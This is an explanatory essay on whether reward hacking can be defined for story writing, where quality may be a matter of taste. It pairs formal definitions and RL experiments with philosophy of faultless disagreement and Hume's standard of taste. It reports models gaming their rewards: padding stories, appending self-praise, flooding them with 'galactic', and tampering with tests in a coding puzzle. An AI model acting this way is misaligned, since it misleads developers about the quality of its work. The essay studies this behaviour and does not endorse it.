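# Can reward hacking be defined where there is no fact of the matter, as in questions of taste?

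## What reward hacking is, and the true reward it presupposes

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system that learns by pursuing a score finds a way to raise that score without serving the purpose for which people chose it. In a standard example, a system playing a boat-racing game learned to spin the boat in circles and pick up bonus items for points instead of following the course. Researchers now also apply the term to language models, including those that write fiction. *Writing-Zero* (2025) counts it as reward hacking when such models pad a piece because longer pieces score higher, or when they append praise or justification of the piece to it.

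Anyone can see that the boat failed, because the point of a race is to finish it. The point of a poem or a story is harder to state, and people disagree about it. This matters because the usual definitions of reward hacking compare the score with the true reward, which is the standard the score stands in for. Where no such standard exists, these definitions have nothing to compare the score with.

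### Training a model to write stories

Suppose a company wants a model that writes good short stories. It starts with a language model that can already write passable ones. The model's *policy* is its learned behaviour, meaning how likely it is to produce each possible story in reply to each prompt. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and error. The model acts and receives a number called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward actions more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this process with a thermostat. Its policy is the rule that turns the heater on or off at each temperature, and its reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

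Nobody can write the reward for a good story in one line, as a designer can for the thermostat, so developers usually ask people to judge outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in the basic form that Lambert describes, has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between outputs and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. Finally, they use the reward model to score new outputs from the first model, and adjust the first model's policy towards outputs that score well.

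In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for short stories on votes from Reddit, where users post stories in answer to a shared prompt. In each of the 43,827 training pairs, the vote counts differed by at least 25 per cent and the winner was the more recent story, so a longer time on the site could not explain its lead. The reward model gives each story a score. If two stories' scores differ by *d*, the predicted probability that readers prefer the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), or 50 per cent for a gap of 0, 73 per cent for a gap of 1 and 88 per cent for a gap of 2. Training adjusts the scores to fit these probabilities to the recorded votes as closely as possible. On pairs set aside for testing, the best reward models picked the readers' favourite 78 per cent of the time.

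Some developers skip this step and use an existing language model, called a *model judge*, to give the verdict. The judge in *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reads a prompt and two stories and picks the better one, considering fit to the prompt, coherence, imagery, tension and narrative substance. A judge can also use a *rubric*, a written list of weighted criteria. To train a model to write long stories, *POLARIS* (2026) used a judge with a story-quality rubric that penalizes, among other things, predictability and cliché.

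The score that training raises is called a *proxy reward*, whether it comes from a reward model or a judge. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write stories, using the LitBench reward model to score them. At each of 200 steps, the model wrote sixteen stories for each of 32 prompts, and the algorithm made stories that scored above the average for their prompt more likely and the others less likely. The reward model's score kept rising. On a separate benchmark, in which a model judge scores 96 stories on 22 criteria, the score reached 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 54.8 by the end of training. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had asked for.

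A single galactic story is not a fault. Baldo and colleagues make this point about a second model, a counsellor that came to begin about 60 per cent of its replies with "Okay", which is harmless once but a problem as a habit. The definitions of reward hacking therefore apply to policies, not single outputs.

The pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the law to Goodhart (1975) and Strathern (1997). *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a version for trained models. Raising the proxy at first also raises the true objective, but at some point the correlation between the two breaks down, and further training lowers the true objective. The story writer's curve has this shape if the benchmark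 tracks a true objective.

### Two formal definitions

Write R for the true reward and P for the proxy reward, and let J(π, R) be the average true reward that a policy π earns, and J(π, P) its average proxy reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call P and R *hackable*, relative to a set of policies Π, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

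J(π, P) < J(π′, P) and J(π, R) > J(π′, R).

That is, moving from π to π′ would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If Π contains no such pair, P is *unhackable*, and raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true 1) above cleaning the other two (proxy 0, true 2). A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot simply picks which rooms to clean.

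Skalse and colleagues prove that if Π contains every policy, including those that act partly at random, P and R are unhackable only when they rank all policies in the same order or when one of them ranks all policies equal. (The theorem assumes only two reward functions, so it also applies to the tastes of two readers.) Almost every useful proxy is therefore hackable, though they caution that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking.

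Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, a paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, find this too strict to be useful and ask two things of a definition. It should distinguish a reasonable proxy from a score that never had anything to do with the goal, since training on an irrelevant score and getting a bad result is a blunder of another kind. It should also fix how bad the result has to be. They meet both demands with a *base policy* π₀, the behaviour that the designers had in view when they chose the proxy. For a language model this is usually the model as it was before training on the reward. P counts as a proxy for R if the two are positively correlated over what the base policy does:

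E[ (P − J(π₀, P))/σ_P × (R − J(π₀, R))/σ_R ] = r, with r > 0.

Here E is the average over the base policy's behaviour, and σ_P and σ_R are the standard deviations of the two rewards over that behaviour. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy π, optimised for such a proxy, earns less true reward than the base policy did:

J(π, R) < J(π₀, R).

One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars influence the flow. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes, because the two are correlated among ordinary drivers. Trained on speed alone, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps, so that highway traffic ran freely while cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward, the negative of total commute time, fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,400.

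The two definitions can disagree about one and the same story writer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it knows three kinds of story.

| Kind of story | Share under the base policy | Proxy reward P | True reward R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tale | 60% | 2 | 2 |
| Comic twist | 30% | 5 | 6 |
| Space epic | 10% | 8 | 4 |

The base policy scores 3.5 on the proxy and 3.4 on the true reward. Training on the proxy to the limit produces a policy that writes only space epics and scores 8 on the proxy and 4 on the true reward. This is not a hack under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The proxy was reasonable, since its correlation with the true reward under the base policy is about 0.75, but training on it raised the true reward from 3.4 to 4. The proxy is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because moving from only comic twists (proxy 5, true 6) to only space epics (proxy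 8, true 4) raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

The first verdict depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose the base policy writes comic twists 80 per cent of the time and the other two kinds 10 per cent each. Its true reward is then 5.4, and the correlation is still positive, at about 0.35. The trained policy writes the same space epics and still earns 4, but it now counts as having hacked its reward. An evaluator who uses this definition is therefore judging what training did to a model rather than how good its stories are.

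### Where the true reward comes from

Both definitions use a true reward, R, but neither paper explains where it comes from. Skalse and colleagues take R as given. They discuss whether a reward function should describe a narrow task or encode broad human values, and conclude that a narrow one would be hackable relative to the broad one, but they do not say what would determine the broad one. Laidlaw and colleagues say only, in a single clause, that the true reward underlies the intent of the system's designer.

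Each of their experiments uses its own R. In the language model experiment, a large reward model serves as R and a smaller one as P. They did not train a policy on the large model for comparison, because they had found that it too could be hacked with enough optimisation. But hacking a reward means doing badly by whatever that reward stands for, so the large model is itself a stand-in, and the true reward is at least one step removed from it.

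Researchers elsewhere also choose an R that they can compute. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model must solve an arithmetic puzzle and can tamper with the test that checks its solution. The proxy is whether the test passes, and the true reward is whether the arithmetic is right. This setting suits the study of reward hacking because the true reward is exact and easy to compute. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions with hints, where the proxy reward is given for the hinted answer and the true reward for the correct one. For some other components of the true reward, it uses a stronger model judge than the one that supplies the proxy.

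Part of a story writer's task resembles the arithmetic. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) has a model judge mark stories pass or fail for grammar and coherence, and a competent editor could check the grammar marks. If training raised the story writer's score while its grammar got much worse, the share of correct sentences could serve as R, and both definitions would apply straightforwardly.

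Fein and colleagues read fifty of their story pairs to find out why the winners won. The winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, while many losers felt dry. Some losing stories had grammatical errors, but these did not generally distinguish them from the winners. The winners had what might be called charm, which has no answer key to check against. Lambert illustrates the same contrast between taste and fact by asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different model, is better, and then asking who is president of the United States.

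### An unmeasured true reward and a missing one

When people say that nobody can write down the true reward R for a story, they could mean that R exists but is hard to measure, or that there is no R.

In a city without sensors, commute times would be a true reward that exists but is not measured. The inequality J(π, R) < J(π₀, R) is still either true or false, even though nobody can check it directly. If two evaluators give opposite answers, at least one of them is wrong, and better instruments would bring their estimates together. If there is no R, the inequality is neither true nor false, because R refers to nothing. Hiring more raters would then only give a more precise measure of what those raters like.

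Researchers use terms that favour the first claim without arguing for it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the true reward as an unobserved objective that captures "what developers actually want". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) calls it unobservable. Both words imply that there is something to observe. Baldo and colleagues likewise treat their story benchmark as an estimate of true response quality, which presupposes that there is a quality to estimate.

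The difficulty of recovering R from people's choices does not settle the matter either. *UBP2* (2026) points out that comparisons reveal which of two things a person values more but not by how much on an absolute scale, so many reward functions fit the same choices equally well. It responds by treating the true reward as a hidden utility that generates the choices. The missing scale is a mild limit on measurement, because the choices still reveal the order of the options. Pooling many people's choices raises a deeper problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the pooled score does not recover a neutral "human preference", because it also reflects how the developers sampled the raters and combined their answers. The score exists regardless, but that does not establish that it measures the quality of the story. Lambert reports that some behavioural economists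 doubt that even individuals have preferences that exist before anyone measures them.

Agreement rates don't settle which of the two claims is right. The LitBench reward models disagreed with readers on 22 per cent of pairs. Some of that disagreement may come from noise in the votes or errors in the models, both of which are compatible with R existing, but some may come from readers wanting different things from a story. Fein and colleagues believe that tastes converge, citing similar reading lists across creative-writing programmes and a psychological study in which expert writers largely agreed in their rankings of poetry and prose. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, take the opposite view and call the idea of a singular ground truth in creative writing "meaningless". Their reward model matched human judgements 68 per cent of the time.

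Li and colleagues nevertheless list reward hacking among the dangers of training a story writer, and describe it as exploiting superficial patterns without developing genuine creative ability. They also reward their reward model for matching the "ground truth", meaning the choice between two stories made by screenwriters or a panel of other models. This is consistent, because it can be a fact that a screenwriter picked the second story even if no fact makes that story better. But calling a pattern "superficial" is a judgement of worth, and a record of choices does not supply one unless somebody explains why those choices should count as the standard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) does name the designer's preferences over outcomes as the source of R. This is close to defining reward hacking by intent, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) does, and for the story writer it would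 make the company's own taste the measure of charm.

### What an evaluator needs from a definition

Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk on the same work, says of the circling boat that "you kind of know it when you see it". With stories, people disagree about what they see, so an evaluator needs a definition that does more than name an impression.

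An evaluator first needs a verdict on the particular model being evaluated. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that Skalse and colleagues' definition does not provide one, because an evaluator can know that a proxy is hackable without knowing whether the policy trained on it does well or badly. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition does provide a verdict, but only if the evaluator already has a true reward, R.

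The evaluator also needs a reason that the people who trained the model would have to accept. In the traffic case that reason is easy to give, because nobody wants to sit on a ramp all day. The developers of the story writer can reply that readers voted for stories like these, that the benchmark's judge is another language model with its own habits, and that its score of 54.8 is just one more opinion. They may be wrong, but the score alone isn't enough to show it.

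Finally, a verdict should point to something that developers can do. Laidlaw and colleagues use their definition to derive a penalty for straying from the base policy. Its strength is σ_P × √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward R, so a weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty. But a developer without an R cannot calculate r. Baldo and colleagues had a language model read samples of the stories during training, look for flaws that the reward model seemed to favour, and write a penalty for each. It produced fifteen for fiction, among them "Overblown cosmic-scale power creep" and "Sentimental epilogue over-extension", and the benchmark score ended at 60.5 instead of 54.8. This method doesn't require a complete account of a good story, but someone, or in this case a language model, still has to decide that a long sentimental epilogue is a flaw, even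 though some readers like them.

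## Deciding what kind of standard a matter of taste has

A developer who dismisses a story's low score as just another opinion assumes that people can disagree about a story without either side being wrong. Philosophers call this faultless disagreement, which Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* defines as a situation where one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia believes Matisse is a better painter than Picasso, and Felicity believes the reverse. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them carefully, and it seems each could hold the view she ought to hold.

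Some disputes about taste involve a mistake. If Bob thinks one film star is prettier than another only because he has forgotten what the second looked like, a photograph would correct him. The claim is that other disputes involve no mistake. If this is true of stories, a critic and a developer could reach opposite verdicts on the same model, and neither would have to change theirs.

### A proof that somebody is wrong

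Kölbel also presents a short argument, from two rules that look hard to deny, that faultless disagreement is impossible. The truth rule is that it is true that *p* if and only if *p*. The mistake rule is that it is a mistake to believe a proposition that is not true. Let *p* be the proposition that the trained model's stories are worse than the base model's.

1. The critic believes that *p*.
2. The developer believes that not-*p*.
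3. Suppose that *p*.
4. Then not-*p* is not true (truth rule).
5. So the developer has made a mistake (mistake rule).
6. Suppose instead that not-*p*.
7. Then *p* is not true (truth rule).
8. So the critic has made a mistake (mistake rule).
9. Either way, one of them has made a mistake.

A developer who thinks there is no fact of the matter might not accept line 9's assumption that either *p* or not-*p* holds, but Wright (2021), in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism and Faultless Disagreement*, gives a version of the argument without it. Suppose that neither person is mistaken. If *p* were true, the developer would be mistaken, so *p* is not true. But then the critic, who believes *p*, is mistaken, which contradicts the supposition.

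Wright used to soften this conclusion with intuitionistic logic, in which disproving "neither is mistaken" does not prove "one or the other is mistaken". He now thinks this is not enough, because holding their views still commits the critic and the developer to regarding each other as mistaken.

In the notation of the formal definitions, *p* is the inequality J(π, R) < J(π₀, R), so each response to the proof is also a view about what the true reward R could be.

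### One standard for everyone

Realists about taste accept every line of the proof. They hold that when two people disagree about how good a story is, one of them is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Taste*, Augustine placed the standard of beauty in the mind of God, and Lord Shaftesbury, writing around 1700, believed in a universal standard for judging it. On this view R exists, and the quality of a story, like the commute times in a city without sensors, is a fact even if nobody can measure it.

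Kölbel objects that people do not treat disagreements about taste as if one side were mistaken. Two people who disagree about how many others are in a room assume that somebody has miscounted, and they count again, but they don't look for an error when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty. A realist can reply that both people may have weighed all the evidence properly and one of them still ended up with a false belief. Kölbel finds this puzzling, because it is hard to see how someone who overlooked nothing and reasoned perfectly could arrive at a falsehood.

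Baker (2014), in *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, adds that this sort of blamelessness is too common to explain what is special about taste. Two people can disagree blamelessly about the price of milk if one of them is going by yesterday's price.

Under realism, someone judging a model can meaningfully accuse it of reward hacking over any feature of a story, but realism gives them no way to settle the accusation when careful readers keep disagreeing.

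### A standard for each reader

Contextualists reject the first two lines of the proof. They think "these stories are worse" is short for something like "these stories are worse by my standard". The critic and the developer are then each talking about their own standard, so there is no single *p* that one believes and the other denies. There is also a separate R for each reader.

The earlier story example shows how this affects a verdict. Its true reward (2 for a plain tale, 6 for a comic twist and 4 for a space epic) can serve as one reader's standard, while a second reader might give the same three kinds of story 3, 6 and 2.

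| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy (60% plain, 30% comic, 10% epic) | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Trained policy (space epics only) | 4 | 2 |

The proxy reward also correlates positively with the second reader's standard under the base policy, at about 0.30. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the trained policy has therefore hacked its reward by the second reader's standard but not by the first's. A contextualist sees no conflict, because each is a fact about a different reader.

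The standard can also belong to a group. Kölbel mentions versions in which "better" refers to the standard of the speaker's circle, or of the experts a society recognises. If "better" referred to the standard of the Reddit users who voted on the LitBench stories, their votes would be direct evidence about R, but the developer would still have to justify choosing that group.

The usual objection to contextualism is that it makes the disagreement disappear. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, compares a dispute as the contextualist describes it to one person saying "My name is John" and another replying "My name is not John". Readers who argue about a story don't think they are each just stating a fact about themselves. Kölbel adds a case in which someone changes their mind. On Monday I believe that Matisse is better and also that I prefer him. By Wednesday, after looking at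 more paintings, I think the first belief was false and the second was true. A contextualist has to say that both were true, since both were about my preferences on Monday.

Some contextualists reply that people in a conversation share a standard, at least while they are talking, and argue about what it implies or should become. MacFarlane accepts that this can explain disagreement within a conversation. But he argues that people can also disagree without being in a conversation, as he does with his ten-year-old self, who used to say that fish sticks are delicious.

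### A standard fixed by whoever is assessing

Relativists about truth agree that the critic believes the proposition that the developer denies, but they change the mistake rule, which produces lines 5 and 8. In Kölbel's revision, it is a mistake to believe a proposition that is not true from one's own perspective. If *p* is true from the critic's perspective and false from the developer's, neither has broken this rule. Kölbel thinks children learn a rule like this when they learn to talk. A teacher who dislikes chocolate ice cream will let a child call it delicious, but will correct a child who calls it delicious without wanting to eat it.

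MacFarlane doubts that this is enough for a real disagreement. If I say at two o'clock that Joe is sitting and you deny it at three, we may both be right, and we have not disagreed. The same is true if each claim is tied to the taste of the person who makes it. He therefore ties a claim's accuracy to the taste of the person who assesses it. The charge of hacking is then inaccurate when the first reader in the table assesses it and accurate when the second does. No assessor can find both sides of the dispute accurate, which is why they disagree. R now stands for the standard of whoever is assessing.

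Wright thinks the disagreement is then no longer faultless, since each side will rightly judge that the other's view is false. MacFarlane's theory does explain why people argue about taste when no neutral truth is available. He suggests that controversy is uncomfortable, and that the discomfort pushes people towards shared tastes, which are useful. On this account, an evaluator who calls a model's stories worse would be partly trying to change the developer's taste.

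Baker objects that relativism counts too many disagreements as faultless. It seems possible to disagree faultlessly about whether Mozart or Beethoven is the better composer, but not about whether Beethoven's Fifth Symphony is better than "Three Blind Mice". Yet if someone's taste really does favor the nursery rhyme, a simple relativist has to treat the two disputes alike. The relativist could say that only refined tastes count, but would then need a measure of refinement that does not vary from person to person, which would bring back some of the objectivity that relativists set out to avoid.

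### Attitudes with no standard behind them

Expressivists hold that judgements of taste are neither true nor false. Someone who calls the space epics worse is voicing an attitude towards them, much as a groan would. The truth rule therefore has nothing to apply to, and the proof stops at lines 4 and 7. There is no R, and the proxy reward does not stand in for the quality of the stories, because there is only the company's approval of them, the critic's disapproval, and ordinary facts about the text and its readers.

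Kölbel argues that expressivists cannot keep both the disagreement and the faultlessness. A. J. Ayer, an early expressivist, gave up the disagreement and wrote that "It is impossible to dispute about questions of value". Simon Blackburn, a later one, rebuilt logic for attitudes so that people could contradict each other about value. But anyone who does that will probably accept that if not-*p*, it is a mistake to judge that *p*. The proof works just as well with this rule, which does not involve truth. Berškytė and Stevens try to combine expressivism with relativism. They keep truth relative to the assessor, but use the expressive side of a judgement, instead of a contradiction, to explain why people with different tastes disagree.

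Wright now defends a position close to expressivism. He thinks claims about basic taste can be true or false, but only in a thin sense. If I call your view of sushi false, I am recording that I disagree with it, not accusing you of a mistake. The mistake rule therefore fails for taste, although it holds for most other subjects.

Some standards still apply to claims of taste. Wright notes that people distinguish "the sushi is delicious" from "I am enjoying the sushi", and retreat from the first to the second when challenged. He lists four grounds for retreating: the person's reactions are unstable, few others share them, they conflict with more important values, or the person is in an unusual state. When the British comedian Tommy Cooper slid down the stage curtain, his audience laughed until they realised that he was dying of a heart attack. Their amusement was real, but it no longer supported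 the claim that the scene was funny.

For stories, this means replacing R with rules about when someone may say "this story is charming" rather than just "I liked it". A reader who loves one story on Monday and is bored by a similar one on Tuesday can say "I liked it" about the first, but should not call the stories charming.

### Hume's true judges

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), starts from two convictions that are in tension. One is that beauty is a feeling in the person who reads or looks, not a quality of the work. Since a feeling does not refer to anything beyond itself, a thousand different feelings about the same poem may all be right. The other is that some comparisons are absurd. Hume likens ranking the poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal to claiming that a molehill is as high as Teneriffe.

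Hume reconciles them by arguing that works have qualities that naturally please or displease people, and that some people respond to these qualities better than others. He borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine. Both say the wine is good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong at the bottom.

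Delicacy, in Hume's sense, is the ability to notice such small ingredients and to feel pleasure or displeasure at them. It is one of five marks of a true judge. A judge also needs practice in the particular art, and should go through a work more than once, because a first reading is hurried and confused. A judge must also compare the work with others, since someone who has seen only crude paintings will admire them too much. Freedom from prejudice means setting aside friendship or quarrels with the author and taking the point of view of the intended audience. The last mark is good sense, which a judge needs to see how the parts of a work fit together and whether they serve its purpose. People with all five marks are rare, and their joint verdict is "the true standard of taste and beauty".

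Even true judges will sometimes disagree, and Hume considers two causes of this blameless: differences in temperament and differences between eras and countries. A reader's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Some people like concise writing and others like ornate writing. He says that people can never reasonably dispute such preferences, because no standard could decide between them.

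#### A ranking with gaps

Baker turns these ideas into a theory of truth. A claim about the value of a work is true if all the true judges who have a view on it accept it, false if they all reject it, and neither if they are divided. Under the original mistake rule, a critic and a developer who disagreed about a claim that divides the judges would both be mistaken, since neither would believe anything true. Baker therefore replaces it with a rule that it is a mistake to hold a view about a work's value that no true judge holds. Under the new rule, neither Mozart's admirer nor Beethoven's admirer is mistaken, but the person who prefers "Three Blind Mice" to the Fifth Symphony is.

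Suppose the two readers in the table are the only true judges. Both rank the comic twist highest, but the first reader prefers the space epic to the plain tale, and the second prefers the reverse. Their joint verdict places the comic twist above the other two and does not rank those two against each other.

This gap is different from a tie. If the plain tale and the space epic were exactly equal, correcting one clumsy sentence in the plain tale would make it the better story. But the first judge, who gives the epic 4 and the plain tale 2, would still prefer the epic. R now ranks only some pairs of stories. It would be true that the stories got worse if training replaced comic twists with space epics, but that claim would be neither true nor false if training replaced plain tales with space epics.

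Baker is using Hume's ideas here, not interpreting him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, Hume thought verdicts of taste have no truth-value, so even the worst critic says nothing false. Some interpreters read his true judges as ideal figures who never disagree. If they are right, the ranking would have no gaps, and Hume's view would give an evaluator as complete a standard as realism does. That reading is hard to reconcile with the passage about Ovid, Horace and Tacitus.

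#### The charge of circularity

Hume asks how anyone can recognise a true judge, and later critics turned this question into an objection. If good stories are the ones that good judges approve, and good judges are the ones who approve good stories, the definitions are circular.

Hume replies that whether someone has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. This seems right for both. *Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) argues that delicacy is harder to establish, because we can only find out whether someone responds to what is fine in a work by looking at their judgements of works.

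Windsor rejects three earlier replies. Peter Kivy proposed that delicacy of taste could be inferred from general emotional sensitivity. But Hume advises people with strong passions to cultivate their taste, which suggests that he did not expect them to have good taste already. Jeffrey Wieand pointed out that the circle affects only our ability to identify true judges, who might exist all the same. That would leave a standard that nobody could use or have any reason to believe in. James Noxon thought the circle harmless because it describes what happens in history, where connoisseurs preserve great works and earn their reputation by appreciating them. This may be accurate, but Hume wanted to justify preferring some people's taste to others', and a description of how reputations form cannot do that.

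Windsor's own reply begins with works that have pleased people in many countries over many centuries, as Homer's have. People can identify these works without first identifying a true judge. They can draw general rules from the works about what pleases and displeases, then test whether a person notices the same qualities when they are faint or mixed with others. For example, one of the disciples in Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus* has a receding hand that is too large. A viewer who spots it, and can appeal to a rule about proportion that the other viewers accept, has given some evidence of delicacy. The rule supports the viewer's judgement as the key in the barrel supported the wine tasters'.

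This removes the circularity, but the standard then depends on the test of time, which is not entirely reliable. Caravaggio himself was out of favour from the middle of the seventeenth century until the early twentieth. It is also doubtful that the same five marks suit every art, since some dance music may be best appreciated while intoxicated. Windsor suggests there may be several "worlds" of shared feeling, each with its own good judges.

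A story that a model wrote last month is too new to have passed such a test. An evaluator who followed Hume would have to choose judges by their responses to older works and then trust their verdicts on new ones. Developers now use held-out judges, whose verdicts were not used in training, in a similar way.

### Six features of one story

All these positions treat "worse" as a single judgement, but a story has many features, and people can be factually wrong about some of them. Suppose the trained model writes a story about a lighthouse keeper who receives a signal from another galaxy. The story twice misspells "lighthouse" as "lighthosue". The keeper's sister drowns in the second scene but is alive and pouring tea in the fifth. The keeper's heart skips a beat on every page, half the text describes the climb up the stairs, and the story ends with a long, tearful reunion.

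A critic objects to all of this and finds the story charmless, while the developer defends it on every point. Both have read it carefully, and each judges by their own settled taste. The last column of the table shows which positions imply that one of them is mistaken, no matter who assesses the dispute.

| Feature | What the critic asserts and the developer denies | Positions that recognise a mistake |
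|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "Lighthosue" is a spelling error | All |
| Plot consistency | The sister's return contradicts her death | All |
| Cliché | The skipping heart is stale | Realism, and probably Hume |
| Pace | The climb is too slow | Realism, and Hume only in extreme cases |
| Sentimentality | The reunion is mawkish | Realism, and Hume if the true judges agree |
| Charm | The story has no charm | Realism, and Hume if the true judges agree |

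Contextualism, relativism and expressivism are treated here as views about taste only, so people who disagree about them can still agree about spelling and plot consistency. Spelling can be checked in a dictionary. The plot can be checked against the text, and the sister's return is an inconsistency if the story doesn't explain it. Whether these errors make the story worse is a separate question. The misspellings might be deliberate because the narrator is a child, and the sister might be a ghost. Hume thought the incoherence of Ariosto's poems was a fault outweighed by their other beauties, but he added that if readers really did take pleasure in the incoherence, it could not be a fault.

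Whether a phrase such as "her heart skipped a beat" is a cliché depends partly on how often it appears in stories, which anyone with a large enough collection can count. It also depends on the reader, since someone who has read very few stories may find the phrase vivid. Hume would say that such a reader lacks practice and comparison, whereas a contextualist would say that the phrase is vivid by that reader's standard and stale by the critic's.

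Hume's examples support the developer on pace, because he calls a preference for concise or copious writing innocent. One side would be mistaken only if the climb were so long that no true judge could enjoy it.

Sentimentality is harder to classify. Hume says that florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon loses its appeal, which suggests that a good judge would tire of the reunion. But he also says that some people prefer the tender to the sublime, and that the young are more easily touched by tender images. A mildly sentimental ending probably falls in a gap, but an ending with tears in every scene probably does not.

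When two stories are close in merit, there is no fact about which is more charming. But the true judges would presumably agree that this story is more charming than a page that repeats the word "galactic" four hundred times, and someone who preferred the page would be mistaken. A simple relativist could not call that person mistaken if their taste really did favour the page.

A task such as story writing therefore mixes features that have a fact of the matter on any view, features that have one only on certain views or in extreme cases, and features that only a realist would insist have one. Even the checkable features don't settle how good the whole story is, because someone has to decide how much each of them counts. Hume describes one reader who is strict about correctness and another who pardons twenty absurdities for one elevated or moving stroke, and he treats this difference, too,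 as blameless. An evaluator can prove to the developer that training doubled the number of spelling errors, but cannot prove in the same way that the errors outweigh a gain in charm.

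## Deciding how much of a true reward the charge needs

The formal definitions of reward hacking treat the true reward R as a function that gives every output a number. No critic has such a function for stories, and on several views of taste none exists. But a critic can say that a model's stories have got worse without scoring them, so the charge may need only a ranking of the stories, or even one that leaves some pairs unranked. Looking at why optimising a proxy goes wrong helps to identify the minimum the charge needs.

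### What happens to features the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world as a list of features, each a number with a lowest possible value. A person's true utility, which corresponds to R, depends on all the features and rises whenever any of them does. The person cannot list everything they care about, so they give a machine a proxy that depends on only some of the features. Raising any feature uses up limited resources, so the machine eventually has to lower one feature to raise another.

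Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimises this proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens with every other pair of features the designers could have chosen.

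Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles on a final state, every feature that the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible value. If one of these features were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly without lowering the proxy, then use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

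*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), a philosophy paper that builds on this model, gives an example with two features, *x* and *y*. Neither can go below 0, and a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True utility is *x* + *y*, but the proxy is *x* alone. Neth suggests happiness and beauty as the features. For the story writer, *x* could be how surprising its stories are and *y* how warm they are, with a limit because a story has only so much room. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a true utility of about 6.64. A machine that maximises surprise ends up with no warmth and a surprise of about 4.25, so its true utility is also about 4.25.

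Whether this is a loss depends on where the machine starts. The model does not specify a route, but suppose the machine first uses any spare resources to add surprise, then gives up warmth to get more surprise.

| Stage | True utility, starting at (3, 3) | True utility, starting at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 |
| Spare resources spent on surprise | 6.58 | 6 |
| Warmth down to 1 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
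| Warmth down to 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The story writer that starts at (3, 3) ends up worse than it began, while the one that starts at (2, 2) ends up slightly better than it began but worse than it was partway through. In both cases, giving up the last unit of warmth gains only 0.08 of surprise. If the starting state represents the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would count only the decline from (3, 3) as reward hacking.

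One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers objected that the model's results depend heavily on the assumption that more of each feature is always better. That assumption can fail for stories, since a tenth twist can ruin a story that nine twists made exciting. Neth points out that the theorem about left-out features still holds, because it only requires the proxy to keep rising with the features it includes.

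The assumption about resources seems more doubtful. Warmth and surprise compete for space, but correct spelling competes with almost nothing, so a machine that ignores spelling has little to gain by ruining it. The theorem also describes only where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there. Baldo and colleagues stopped training their story writer after 200 steps, and we can't tell from the model how close to the end that would be.

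### A scale, a best state or an ordering

When the left-out features reach their minimum, the result is bad only if those features matter enough. Neth compares three conditions that express this, and they require very different things of the true reward.

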